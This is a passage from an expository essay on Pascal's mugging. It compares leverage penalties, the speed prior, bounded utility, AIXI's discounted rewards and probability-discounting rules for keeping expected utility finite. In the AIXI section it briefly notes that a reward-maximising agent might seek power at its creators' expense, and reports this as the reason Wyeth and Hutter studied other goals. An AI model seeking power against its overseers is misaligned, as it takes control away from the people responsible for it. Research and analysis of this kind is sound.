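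Mennen also rejects the distinction between seeing evidence and imagining it. Suppose you think the sky has one chance in 10^12 of opening, and that if it did, you would give the mugger one chance in 1,000 of being honest. The probability that he is honest must then already be at least 10^(−15). Someone who puts that probability at 1/3↑↑↑3 must also accept that the chance of ever having good reason to raise it to 10^(−15) is at most 10^15/3↑↑↑3. The mathematician in Yudkowsky's example had not yet thought of the lemma, but someone who has already thought through what the open sky would show can't use a lack of computing power as an excuse.

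The probabilities also don't have to be so small to add up to 1. A person can consider far fewer than 10^(10^26) hypotheses, so Mennen suggests never giving a factual hypothesis a probability below about 10^(−10^26). Even the complexity penalty gives weights that sum to at most 1 without making the mugger's short story anywhere near that improbable.

I think these arguments succeed against Yudkowsky's description of his own beliefs. They are weaker against the leverage penalty itself, because a designer could build an agent that applied it consistently and turned down the bet.

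### A world full of copies

Mennen also argues against the penalty itself. Hanson's count assumes that the agent might have been anybody, so being the one person with power is an extraordinary coincidence. Suppose instead that there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent. A Matrix Lord, Yudkowsky's name for a mugger whose powers are real, approaches one copy and will kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay. Mennen thinks the agent should choose the policy that looks best before it knows which copy it is. All the copies will follow that policy, including the one that meets the Matrix Lord. This requires no coincidence, so Hanson's count gives no reason to reduce the probability of this world to 1/3↑↑↑3.

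Readers answered that the agent should also consider worlds with just as many copies but no Matrix Lords, only ordinary people who occasionally pretend to be one. These worlds are much more probable, and in them a policy of paying would cost an enormous number of copies five dollars each. In *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, Mennen accepts this point but also considers even larger worlds.

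The table shows the rest of the argument, where N is 3↑↑↑3. The figures assume that impostors approach one in every 10^10 copies, that five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, and that a world with real Matrix Lords is 10^100 times less probable than one of the same size with only impostors. They leave out the few bits needed to describe a larger world.

| World added to the calculation | Weighted effect of a policy of paying | Better policy so far |
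|---|---|---|
| N copies, one of whom meets a real Matrix Lord | Saves N × 10^(−100) lives | Pay |
| N copies, with only impostors | Costs N × 10^(−13) lives | Refuse |
| N² copies, of whom N meet real Matrix Lords | Saves N² × 10^(−100) lives | Pay |
| N² copies, with only impostors | Costs N² × 10^(−13) lives | Refuse |

Worlds with N³ copies reverse the answer twice more, and the reversals continue without end. Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1. He had earlier argued that an agent that values every life equally should pay. He withdraws that claim here because the answer depends on which world the agent happens to consider last.

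The disagreement is partly about how an agent should treat its own existence as evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the agent weighs the possible worlds and then regards itself as a random inhabitant of the real one. Its chance of being the one person among N who has power is then 1/N, as Hanson's count requires. Under the self-indication assumption, the agent also weights each world in proportion to its population, and this factor of N cancels the 1/N.

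Mennen argues that an agent that values every life equally should bet as the self-indication assumption recommends. Suppose a fair coin determines whether one person or two people exist, and everyone who exists bets that there are two. They win two bets if they are right and lose only one if they are wrong, so this policy is worth following at odds of up to 2 to 1. But under the algorithmic prior the expected population is infinite, so the self-indication assumption gives no well-defined probabilities either.

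Reality fluid, or any other measure with a finite total, would prevent this. Suppose an agent thinks its own share of the total is 10^(−100). Everything else together is then at most 10^100 times as important as the agent. The mugger can control 3↑↑↑3 times as much as the agent's share only if that share is really no more than 1/3↑↑↑3. If the agent thinks the probability of this is below 10^(−100), it expects to gain less than the equivalent of its own life by paying, and it can refuse if the probability is lower still. However, Mennen sees no strong reason to believe in such a fluid, and he asks why, if it doesn't exist, people should matter less because they live in one part of the universe instead of another.

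### A mugger who has nothing to gain

Two days after Mennen's first post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued for a different answer in a reply to Yudkowsky. He would refuse the mugger in the alley but pay him once the sky opened. He calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" that adjusts probabilities to avoid an unwelcome decision.

In his view, the mugger's motive changes once the sky opens. Before that, anyone can make up a large number, and an agent known to pay would attract people who do. Real muggers carry guns instead of bananas because people hand over money at gunpoint. Opening the sky costs more than five dollars, and somebody who can do it has easier ways to get money, so paying him doesn't encourage ordinary fraudsters.

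Mowshowitz keeps two lessons from the leverage penalty. An agent shouldn't reward people for naming larger numbers, and it should discount apparent chances to do enormous good, because most of them turn out to be mistakes.

This is good advice for dealing with people, but a commenter objected that the lives on offer outweigh any harm that fraudsters could do, unless the chance that the mugger is honest is already tiny. Mowshowitz answered that his probability is that low before he meets a mugger, and that he allows himself to raise it inconsistently when someone makes the claim. He therefore relies on much the same kind of revision as Yudkowsky. He adds that the people in other worlds, and the Matrix Lords themselves, may reason as he does, so a policy of paying liars could also do enormous harm. The agent then has to compare enormous numbers on both sides of the decision.

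### Penalising the utility itself

Hanson's penalty is based on the number of people affected, so it doesn't cover a threat to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3, as a comment on the LessWrong post *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out. Counting causal nodes instead of people would cover a single life of 3↑↑↑3 years, since a longer life contains more events, but not suffering that is more intense without involving more events.

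A mugger could also offer to create 3↑↑↑3 people who don't yet exist. If the agent refuses, the world remains small, and being one of its few inhabitants is not surprising. The penalty then depends on what the agent will do.

One can close these gaps by penalising utility directly. Let S be the largest difference in utility that the agent's choice makes under a hypothesis, and give the hypothesis a weight proportional to

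2^(−K) / (1 + S)

Multiplying the weight by S gives less than 2^(−K), so these products add up to a finite total, whether the stakes are lives, years or the intensity of one person's pain.

The drawback is that an agent's beliefs about the world now depend on its values. Suppose two physicists have the same data and the same complexity penalty, but only one of them cares about people in the distant future. That physicist gives the colleague's equations for dark energy a prior of about one in a googolplex, while the other gives them an ordinary prior. The probabilities also depend on the unit of utility. Measuring it in days of life instead of lives makes S some 20,000 times larger, although the agent's preferences are the same.

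Defenders of such priors compare them to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Nobody can justify that preference by experience without assuming it, but learning seems impossible without it. They say an agent must likewise assume a penalty on large stakes to make decisions at all. But we have some reason to trust Occam's razor because it has led to successful predictions, and a penalty on utility doesn't obviously improve any prediction. As Yudkowsky said of the atomic bomb, the harm an event would cause doesn't make it less likely. Where Hanson's count applies, it avoids this objection because it depends on how many people can occupy a position, not on how good or bad the results would be.

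### The cost of finding one person

Hanson's count treats every inhabitant of a world as equally likely to be the agent. The algorithmic prior suggests charging for the bits it takes to say which inhabitant the agent is. To predict what the agent sees, a program has to generate a world and then locate the agent in it, so

length of the whole program ≈ K(world) + bits needed to locate the agent

Locating a typical person in a world of N people takes about log2 N bits, which reduces the weight by a factor of about N. For one life among 10^80, that is 266 bits. Readers of *Pascal's Muggle* suggested that the leverage penalty is a special case of this penalty for location.

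A penalty for location would explain why bystanders should be as sceptical as the person the mugger approaches. One reader asked about people in the street who overhear the offer. They have no power over the 3↑↑↑3 lives, so the leverage penalty seems to let them believe the mugger, but anyone who stepped forward to pay would have to stop believing him. The location penalty gives everyone in the street similar beliefs, because standing next to the one person with power is also an extremely rare position.

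Another reader compared the mugger to a lottery official. The reader used larger numbers, but suppose a trillion people enter a lottery with one winner, and pranksters dressed as officials visit one person in a million. There are then a million pranksters and one real official. When someone arrives at the winner's door and asks for her identity card, she and her neighbours should all think he is about a million times more likely to be a prankster than a real official.

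The resemblance does not hold for people in unusual positions. A special person can have a far shorter address than most of the population, just as 3↑↑↑3 has a far shorter description than most thousand-digit numbers. For example, a program could search the world for the person on whose decision the most lives depend. If that program is 1,000 bits long, it is the same length in a world of ten people as in a world of 3↑↑↑3. The penalty for being that person is then at most a factor of 2^1,000, or about 10^301, which is too small to make a practical difference when 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake.

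At most 2^1,000 people in any world can have such short addresses, so nearly everybody in a very large world still gets the full penalty for location. But the mugger's story requires only one exception, and the person with the most power is easy to specify because that position is so unusual.

An agent that wants to keep Hanson's limit of 100/X therefore has to give equal weight to all the inhabitants of a world, and the algorithmic prior gives no reason to do so. A program that searches for the right life would have to examine 3↑↑↑3 lives before finding it, but the prior penalises only the program's length, not its running time.

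## Penalising hypotheses that need long computations

If the prior divided each program's weight by its running time, a program that had to search through 3↑↑↑3 lives would lose nearly all its weight, so the mugger's claim would become less probable as the number he named grew. Expected utility would then be finite, provided utility grows no faster than running time and every hypothesis is a program for a whole world, including the people the agent never sees.

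### Running every program in phases

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and devoted *The Speed Prior* (2002) to it, five years before Yudkowsky posted his thought experiment. Schmidhuber imagines a computer that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length l ≤ i bits gets 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the previous one, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight.

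A program of l bits that needs t steps first finishes in phase l + log2 t, rounded up. That phase has a weight of about 2^(−l)/t. Schmidhuber multiplies this by 2^(−l), the chance of tossing the program's bits with a coin, which gives about 2^(−2l)/t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that counts the length only once:

weight of a program = 2^(−l) / t

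The calculations below use this variant, which is simpler and more favourable to the mugger. Doubling a program's running time lowers its prior weight by the same factor as adding one bit to its length.

Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes on a machine with limited resources and is less likely to compute those that need more resources. He therefore postulates that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. His reason for the penalty is unrelated to large stakes.

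### Why the sum converges

Suppose each program generates a world, and the utility of that world is at most the number of steps the program runs. This is true if each life counts for 1 and the program simulates people one by one, because every person takes at least one step. Then

expected utility ≤ Σ (2^(−l) / t) × t = Σ 2^(−l) ≤ 1

The last step uses the Kraft inequality. As with the leverage penalty, an observation with prior probability q cannot raise the limit above 1/q.

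De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a computable, positive lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis. A program that runs for t steps has a weight of at most 1/t, so such a bound would also limit how long each halting program can run. We could then tell whether any given program halts by running it up to its limit, but no general method can do this for every program.

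The mugger's program needs at least 3↑↑↑↑3 steps to simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people one by one. If his story takes 332 bits, its weight is at most 2^(−332) divided by 3↑↑↑↑3, so it contributes at most about 10^(−100) expected deaths, and adding another arrow to the number would not increase this.

That is the calculation before he speaks. Afterwards, the agent must compare his story with the hypothesis that he is lying, and the liar's world takes time to compute too. Suppose it takes T steps, each victim takes s steps, and the mugger's powers take M bits to describe. The odds that he can and will kill n people are then about

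2^(−M) × T / (T + n × s)

Multiplying by n gives an expected number of deaths that never exceeds 2^(−M) × T/s, where T/s is the number of victims a computer could simulate in the time it takes to compute the ordinary world. If T/s is a googol and the mugger's powers take 332 bits to describe, the limit is about one life, which is enough to justify paying five dollars. If they take 400 bits, the limit is about 4 × 10^(−21) lives. Either way, the mugger gains almost nothing by naming a number far above T/s.

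### When utility outgrows running time

The argument fails if utility grows even slightly faster than running time. Suppose a world that takes t steps has a utility of t × log2(log2 t). For each k, a short program can compute the t at which log2(log2 t) reaches k² and run for that many steps. As in the proof for the algorithmic prior, 2^(−l) is at least c/k² for some fixed c, so each of these programs contributes at least c and the sum diverges again. The same proof works with any computable factor that grows without limit in place of log2(log2 t).

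Utility can easily outgrow running time when it doesn't depend on separate lives. In 1,000 steps, a machine can write a number with nearly 1,000 binary digits, which can be close to 10^301. If an agent values the number on a screen, the penalty of 1,000 hardly matters. The same happens if a program can store the intensity of one person's suffering as a number.

Copies are harder to judge, because a program could compute one life and reuse the result for 3↑↑↑3 identical people. Whether that counts as one life or 3↑↑↑3 depends on the agent's values, and the convergence proof holds only if it counts as one.

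### Victims nobody sees

Schmidhuber's prior assigns weights to strings of observations, and it penalises a program for the time it takes to print the string. But the mugger's victims are outside the simulation, where the agent can't observe them. A program can print everything the agent sees and only then start simulating and killing 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and those later steps don't reduce its weight.

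An agent whose utility depends only on its perceptions wouldn't care about these people. For an agent that does care, the penalty must cover every step needed to compute the world, whether or not the agent sees the result. This changes Schmidhuber's definition and gives zero weight to any world that never ends.

The penalty also explains why the agent keeps its money. Two programs can produce the same conversation in the alley, one that simulates the victims and one that doesn't. The second is faster by a factor of up to 3↑↑↑↑3, so the agent concludes that the victims almost certainly don't exist. But the same reasoning applies to anyone else the agent will never meet.

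### Galaxies on a painted backdrop

Yudkowsky raised this objection in *Pascal's Mugging*. He calls a penalty on time or memory "a hack that solves the problem", but asks whether explanations that need more computation are really less likely. Such a penalty seems to favour a world in which a computer runs a coarse simulation of his mind over one with real quantum physics. It might also favour a world in which the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

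The strength of the objection depends on how much time the shortcut saves. Simulating one person instead of eight billion is at most eight billion times faster, which offsets only 33 bits of extra program length, or about four characters of text. The code needed to select what to leave out and conceal the omission would probably be longer than that. So the speed prior may well give a higher probability to the program that simulates everybody.

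Quantum physics makes the objection much stronger. The known general methods for simulating a quantum system exactly on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. For 10^16 particles, far fewer than a grain of sand contains, they could take around 2^(10^16) steps, a penalty of 10^16 bits. By Yudkowsky's estimate of a megabit per second, a century of sensory data comes to about 3 × 10^15 bits. A program that stores everything a person will ever see therefore has a higher weight than one that computes the grain of sand exactly, and a coarse simulation would have a higher weight still.

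Schmidhuber treats such consequences as predictions. In *The New AI* (2003), he says the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far. He expects apparently random events, such as neutron decay, to follow some undiscovered fast algorithm. He also predicts that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because simulating them would take too many resources. A large quantum computer that did work well would be strong evidence against his prior.

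A commenter in the forum discussion *It’s the program length that matters not it’s time or memory performance* agrees that the prior would heavily favour low-fidelity simulations, but isn't sure that this counts against the prior. Another argument in the discussion is that if a program has twice as much overhead for simulating one person as for another, the person with less overhead should "in some sense exist twice as much". This makes the penalty a claim about how much each person exists, and it is hard to see what evidence could support such a claim.

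Believing that the world takes little computation protects the agent from the mugger, because it makes T smaller and so lowers the limit on expected deaths. This protection is strongest when the agent assigns the lowest probability to the rest of the world existing.

### Prediction and computing time

Filan and colleagues proved the first general results on how well speed priors predict. The results cover sequences that some program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length, such as its cube. They also cover random data from distributions that a program can estimate in polynomial time. The table gives the results for the first n digits.

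| | Schmidhuber's prior | The variant |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | About 2^(−2l)/t | 2^(−l)/t |
| Errors on a polynomial-time sequence | At most about log n | At most about log n |
| Extra loss on random data | No useful bound known | At most about √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior for any string of n digits | Exponential at most, but not polynomial | Doubly exponential at most, but not polynomial |
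| Time along a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial | Exponential at most |

Schmidhuber's prior gives random data too little weight because it counts a program's length twice. A record of n coin tosses usually needs a program of about n bits, so the prior gives it a weight of roughly 2^(−2n), although its true probability is 2^(−n). Filan and colleagues suspect that the variant's guarantee for random data doesn't hold for Schmidhuber's prior.

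The variant takes longer to approximate because it gives more weight to long programs. After ten phases, or about 18,000 steps, the total weight still missing from the approximation to Schmidhuber's prior is at most 0.001. For the variant, their bound guarantees this only after 1,999 phases, or about 10^605 steps.

Their proof that neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation resembles Putnam's argument about computable priors. Such an approximation should make few errors on any polynomial-time sequence, but it would get every digit wrong on at least one.

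Both priors are computable, unlike the ordinary algorithmic prior, but this doesn't make expected utility computable. If utility equals running time, each halting program contributes 2^(−l) under the variant. The total is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts, which no program can compute. A ten-bit program that is still running will add 1/1,024 of a life if it ever halts, and the agent may never find out whether it does.

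Even the polynomial time in the table can be impractical, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(2l), where l is the length in bits of the program that generates the sequence. If that program contains a 128-bit encryption key, the factor is at least 2^256, or about 10^77. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* notes that learning problems as general as the ones it considers are intractable if standard conjectures in cryptography are true. A good cipher can turn a short key into a long sequence that looks random, and a predictor that learned such sequences efficiently would break the cipher.

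Later work mostly looks for versions that are easier to handle. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) considers only programs of a fixed length, since running every program for every amount of time is impractical. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) replaces Turing machines with circuits, partly because nobody knows an effective way to search through all Turing machines. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) finds that the speed prior assigns almost no probability to later finding a shorter description of the same data. The program producing that description would have to be too slow to have finished already, and the prior gives slow programs little weight.

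*Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) measures complexity partly by the size of the smallest straight-line program, a list of rules that each join two earlier pieces of a string. Each rule can at most double the length, so n rules produce at most about 2^n symbols. A record with one symbol for each of 3↑↑↑3 victims therefore needs about log2(3↑↑↑3) rules. If each rule takes at least one bit to encode, the record's weight is at most about 1/3↑↑↑3, without a separate penalty for time. But a straight-line program can't express most of the short computations that the algorithmic prior was meant to include.

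### A chance of failure at every step

In an online discussion of the mugging, a commenter suggested another way to discount long computations. Suppose each step has a probability of 1/R of making the whole computation fail. The weight of a program is then

2^(−l) × (1 − 1/R)^t

If R is 10^15, a program that runs for 1,000 steps loses a trillionth of its weight. One that runs for 10^15 steps keeps about 37 percent, and the weight of one that runs for 10^20 steps is divided by about 10^43,429. Once t is well above R, this penalty is far harsher than dividing by t.

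If utility equals t, each program contributes at most about 0.37 × R × 2^(−l), so the total is at most about 0.37 × R. The total also stays finite if utility grows as t², t³ or any other fixed power of t, whereas the speed prior's sum would diverge. But if utility grows as 2^t, the total diverges for any realistic R, so the number on the screen remains a problem. The prior is computable, because running every program for about 14 × R steps would find all but a millionth of the total weight.

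The commenter wants the agent to estimate R from experience, and thinks evidence about how long the universe will last would let it reject the mugger. But the mugger claims that his computer is outside our universe, where such evidence may not apply. If a computer has run for 10^20 steps without failing, that is good evidence that R isn't much smaller than 10^20, but we can't tell from this whether R is 10^30 or 3↑↑↑3.

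An agent that is unsure of R needs a prior for it. If the probability that R exceeds r is 1/r, averaging over all values of R multiplies a program's weight by about 1/t, which gives the variant of the speed prior again. If the agent uses the algorithmic prior for R instead, a value as large as the mugger's running time takes only a few dozen bits to specify. With that value, his computation has about a 37 percent chance of finishing, so the threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people is practically as large as before.

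## Keeping the prior and changing how utilities are counted

An agent can also keep its beliefs about the mugger but change how much his threat counts. The simplest way is to bound its utility function, so that beyond some point further deaths hardly affect its decisions.

### A limit on the stakes

Let the worst possible outcome have utility 0 and the best have utility L. For every action a,

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o) ≤ L × Σ P(o given a) ≤ L

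If utility is bounded, expected utility is finite under any prior whose probabilities sum to at most 1, including the algorithmic prior, and it stays finite after any evidence. De Blanc's theorems don't apply, because they require unbounded utility.

The limit also caps the value of a single offer. The agent's answer matters only if the mugger is telling the truth, and then it can change utility by at most L. If the probability of that is p, the offer is worth at most p × L. If L is the value of 10^15 lives and p is 10^(−100), the offer is worth at most 10^(−85) of a life, whether the mugger threatens a quadrillion people or 3↑↑↑↑3. Five dollars, valued at a thousandth of a life, is worth at least 10^82 times as much.

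Bounded utility also makes the choice of universal machine less important. In an earlier example, a threat to a googol people took 400 bits to describe on one machine and 100 bits on another, and only the agent using the second machine paid. If utility is capped at 10^15 lives, the expected loss is less than 10^(−15) of a life even on the second machine, so both agents refuse to pay.

A lower limit protects the agent better. With L at 10^15 lives, the mugger gets his five dollars only if p is above 10^(−18), which means his story must be shorter than about 60 bits. If his powers take 332 bits to describe, the limit has to be below about 10^97 lives to rule out every threat he could make. An agent with a limit of a googolplex has finite expected utilities, but the mugger can still rob it by threatening 10^110 people. That number is so far below the limit that the agent values each life almost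 fully, and the expected loss is about ten billion lives.

Even a low limit allows muggings based on less extravagant stories. The stranger in Balfour's pub wanted a pint to help save humanity, and his victim gave the story one chance in 10^15. If the whole human future is worth at most 10^15 lives, and humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out later anyway, buying the pint is still worth up to a hundredth of a life, or 200 days, so the victim would probably still buy it.

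### Lives near the limit

To see what a limit implies about additional lives, suppose a world in which n people live good lives has utility

U(n) = L × n / (n + L)

with L still at 10^15. In a world of ten billion people, one more life adds almost exactly 1. In a world of 10^15 people it adds a quarter, and in a world of 10^18 people about a millionth, so saving a million people there counts for as much as saving one person in the smallest world.

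Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find this hard to accept. They say it is implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would be trivial just because many good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

The algorithmic prior makes the problem worse, because it always gives some probability to the hypothesis that the people in remote galaxies don't exist. Suppose an agent is almost certain that the world contains 10^30 people, but gives one chance in a trillion to a hypothesis on which nearly all of them are an illusion and only ten billion are real. A life adds about 10^(−30) in the large world and about 1 in the small one. The agent would therefore rather save one person if the small world is real than 10^17 people if the large one is. Its choices can now depend mainly on improbable worlds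 with small populations, instead of improbable worlds with enormous ones.

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens people, so the agent also needs a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas think this is even less plausible than a limit on how good they can get, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. The limit also leads the agent to take strange gambles. If the formula above measures the harm of n deaths, 10^18 deaths are 99.9 percent as bad as anything could be. To avoid them, the agent would accept a 99.8 percent chance of 3↑↑↑3 deaths and a 0.2 percent chance of none.

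One might instead apply the limit to the difference the agent's own choice makes, so that remote populations drop out of the calculation. But then its preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose three hypotheses are equally probable, and three actions save the following numbers of lives, in units of 10^15:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
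| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The value of a difference levels off as the difference grows, so let a difference of one unit count as 1 and a difference of two units as 1.5. A beats B by one unit under the first and third hypotheses and loses by two units under the second, so A wins by 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. By the same calculation, the agent prefers B to C and C to A. Someone could therefore charge the agent a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle as often as they liked.

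### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has to accept something unpalatable here. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting them is less than one in 10^21.

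A theory is "reckless" if it recommends accepting all the trades, and "timid" if it recommends refusing one of them, however large the next prize. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, and so give up the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. An agent that applies the formula above to years of life accepts the first eighteen trades and refuses the nineteenth, which would have turned 10^18 years into 10^19.

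This trilemma doesn't depend on the agent's prior, because the devil states the odds. A complexity penalty or a leverage penalty can lead an agent to conclude that it will never meet such a devil, but the agent still needs some view of what a genuine ticket would be worth.

Timidity can also affect choices with ordinary odds. Suppose a coin toss gives someone 10^10 years of happiness on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, they should refuse to swap this for 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas consider such a refusal implausibly cautious.

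### AIXI's rewards

Hutter's AIXI avoids divergence by limiting both the size of each reward and the weight of later ones. Its total reward is

γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + γ_3 r_3 + …

where r_t is the reward at step t, chosen from a finite set, and the discount factors γ_t have a finite sum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ_t is 2^(−t), the total never exceeds 1.

AIXI needs both discounting and a limit on rewards. Without discounting, a short program could give a reward of 1 at every step for 3↑↑↑3 steps. Another short program could give a reward of 3↑↑↑3 at step ten if rewards had no limit, and discounting would only divide it by 1,024.

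The most a mugger can promise AIXI is the highest reward at every remaining step. If paying him would lose AIXI a millionth of the most reward it could still receive, it refuses whenever the chance that he is honest is below one in a million. His victims matter to AIXI only through their effect on its rewards. The drawback is that AIXI gives little weight to the distant future. With these discount factors, everything after step 20 makes up less than a millionth of the possible total, though AIXI could look further ahead with a slower discount.

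### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Wyeth and Hutter wanted to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward, partly because an agent that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever they reward it for. In their version, a utility function assigns a value to the whole history of actions and perceptions. Some hypotheses in the prior predict only the beginning of a history, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. The agent therefore needs a way to interpret the missing probability, an issue that ordinary AIXI can ignore.

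Suppose the prior gives the history so far a weight of 0.10 and its two possible continuations weights of 0.05 and 0.04, so 0.01 is missing. One interpretation is that the agent may die at this point, so its utility function must also assign values to histories that end. Another is that the prior does not specify how to divide the 0.01 between the continuations. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for every way of dividing it.

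For the second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which comes from the theory of imprecise probability. When utility is never negative, it is

∫ ν(U ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity

where ν(U ≥ b) is the probability that the prior definitely assigns to a utility of b or more. Suppose the prior gives 50 percent to histories worth 4, 20 percent to histories worth 10 and 10 percent to histories worth 0, and leaves 20 percent undecided among all of these. A utility of at least 4 then has a guaranteed probability of 0.7, and a utility of 10 has 0.2. The integral is 4 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 4. This is the same as assuming that the undecided 20 percent goes to the worst histories possible, so the method is pessimistic.

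Treating the missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 but each time has an even chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t), so always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability is death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, and the agent plays safe. If it is ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still pays 1 at every step because that is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

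Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a reward of 0 is possible and no rewards are negative, the Choquet integral gives exactly the value that AIXI normally assigns to a policy. With negative rewards, the death interpretation can make an agent suicidal, because death ends its losses.

They also prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. There are finitely many actions and perceptions, so there are only finitely many ways to behave up to any given step. Any infinite sequence of ever better policies therefore contains a subsequence whose members agree with one another for more and more steps. This subsequence approaches a limiting policy, and continuity ensures that its value is the limit of their values.

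A bounded utility function can still leave the agent without a best policy, as with the button whose reward grows the longer the agent waits. The utility function in that example isn't continuous, and neither is U(n) if the agent applies it to all the lives it ever sees saved. In a history where it never sees anyone saved, the final utility could still be anything from 0 to nearly L at every step. Giving less weight to lives saved later would fix this.

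Their main computability result is that if a program can approximate both the utility function and the environment's probabilities from below, another program can approximate from below the Choquet value of every policy and the best value among all policies. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards are negative. Even where the result holds, the agent's estimates for two actions can keep overtaking each other, as they did with the two muggers. The paper also says that a utility function that can be approximated from below is automatically continuous. This seems to be a slip, because the button example has such a function but no best policy.

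None of this would make unbounded utility safe, because the Choquet integral can still be infinite when utility is never negative. Its pessimism applies only to the missing probability, and the mugger's program keeps its full weight because it keeps making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability is a chance of death, and they don't think ignorance alone justifies pessimism.

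### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

Another way to keep the prior unchanged is to ignore any outcome that is too improbable. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this rule in 2019, writing that "small probabilities should be discounted down to zero before maximizing expected utility" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*). He named it Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed in 1714 to treat very small probabilities as zero.

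Monton makes his case with a more disturbing version of the mugging. A stranger hands you a baby and says that if you torture it, you will spare a great many creatures in a distant galaxy from terrible suffering. If the probability that he is right doesn't fall as the number grows, torturing the baby maximizes expected utility once the number is large enough. If you ignore probabilities below, say, one in 10^18, you can dismiss the stranger whatever number he names.

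The trouble is that any event can be divided into parts that fall below the threshold. Suppose a treatment has an even chance of giving a patient ten more years of life, and someone in the next room tosses a coin sixty times. The probability that the patient gains ten years and the tosses come up in a particular sequence is about 4 × 10^(−19). An agent that applies the threshold to each such combination ignores all of them and sees no benefit in the treatment. This is the natural way to apply the threshold with an algorithmic prior, because each hypothesis is a program that specifies everything the agent will observe, including each coin toss.

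In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists this dependence on how we describe the world as one of four costs of ignoring improbable states. The agent also becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one when both are below the probability threshold, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one when both are that improbable. Finally, it refuses every bet on an excluded state, however good the odds, because it treats that state as impossible.

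Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version called tail discounting. The agent ranks an action's possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the worst and best tails, each with probability ε. It then takes the expected value of the rest and uses the tails only to break ties. Irrelevant coin tosses no longer matter, because equally good outcomes stay together in the ranking. Expected value is also finite under an algorithmic prior, because the outcomes left after removing the top tail are all below some finite level.

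That level can still be enormous. If ε is 10^(−18), the 49-bit program whose output exceeds Graham's number is still counted unless the rest of the hypothesis adds more than about ten bits. Describing any realistic world should take far more than ten bits, though the number depends on the universal machine.

Outcomes near the threshold cause a different problem. Beckstead and Thomas point out that creating 10^80 lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability slightly above it. Under an algorithmic prior, adding one bit to a program can move an outcome below the threshold, because it halves the program's weight. Since programs can approximate these weights only from below, an agent whose estimate is just under the threshold may never find out whether the true value is above it.

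The rule places no limit on a mugger whose claim is probable enough to pass the threshold. If ε is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize beats any certain prize. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise version of the rule, including tail discounting, either leads to such verdicts or makes the agent's preferences circular. Cibinel also argues that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

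### Cutting off long hypotheses

Under the algorithmic prior, a threshold for single hypotheses is roughly a limit on their length. Suppose an agent considers only programs of at most N bits that halt, and each one outputs the number of lives at stake. There are finitely many of these, so the sum is finite. The largest outcome is B(N), the Busy Beaver function from earlier. It has a weight of at least 2^(−N), and all the weights together sum to at most 1, so

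B(N) / 2^N ≤ expected lives at stake ≤ B(N)

For N = 1,000, the two ends differ by a factor of about 10^301. B(1,000) is far larger than Graham's number, so dividing it by that factor barely changes it. The sum is effectively the largest number that 1,000 bits can describe.

The shorter hypotheses hardly matter. If c bits of instructions are enough to raise 2 to the power of a program's output, adding them to the shortest program for B(N − c) gives a program of at most N bits that outputs 2^B(N − c). B(N) is therefore at least that large. All the programs of up to N − c bits together contribute at most B(N − c) lives, which is no more than the base-2 logarithm of B(N). Since c might be a few dozen, the agent's choice depends mostly on hypotheses whose lengths are within a few dozen bits of the cutoff.

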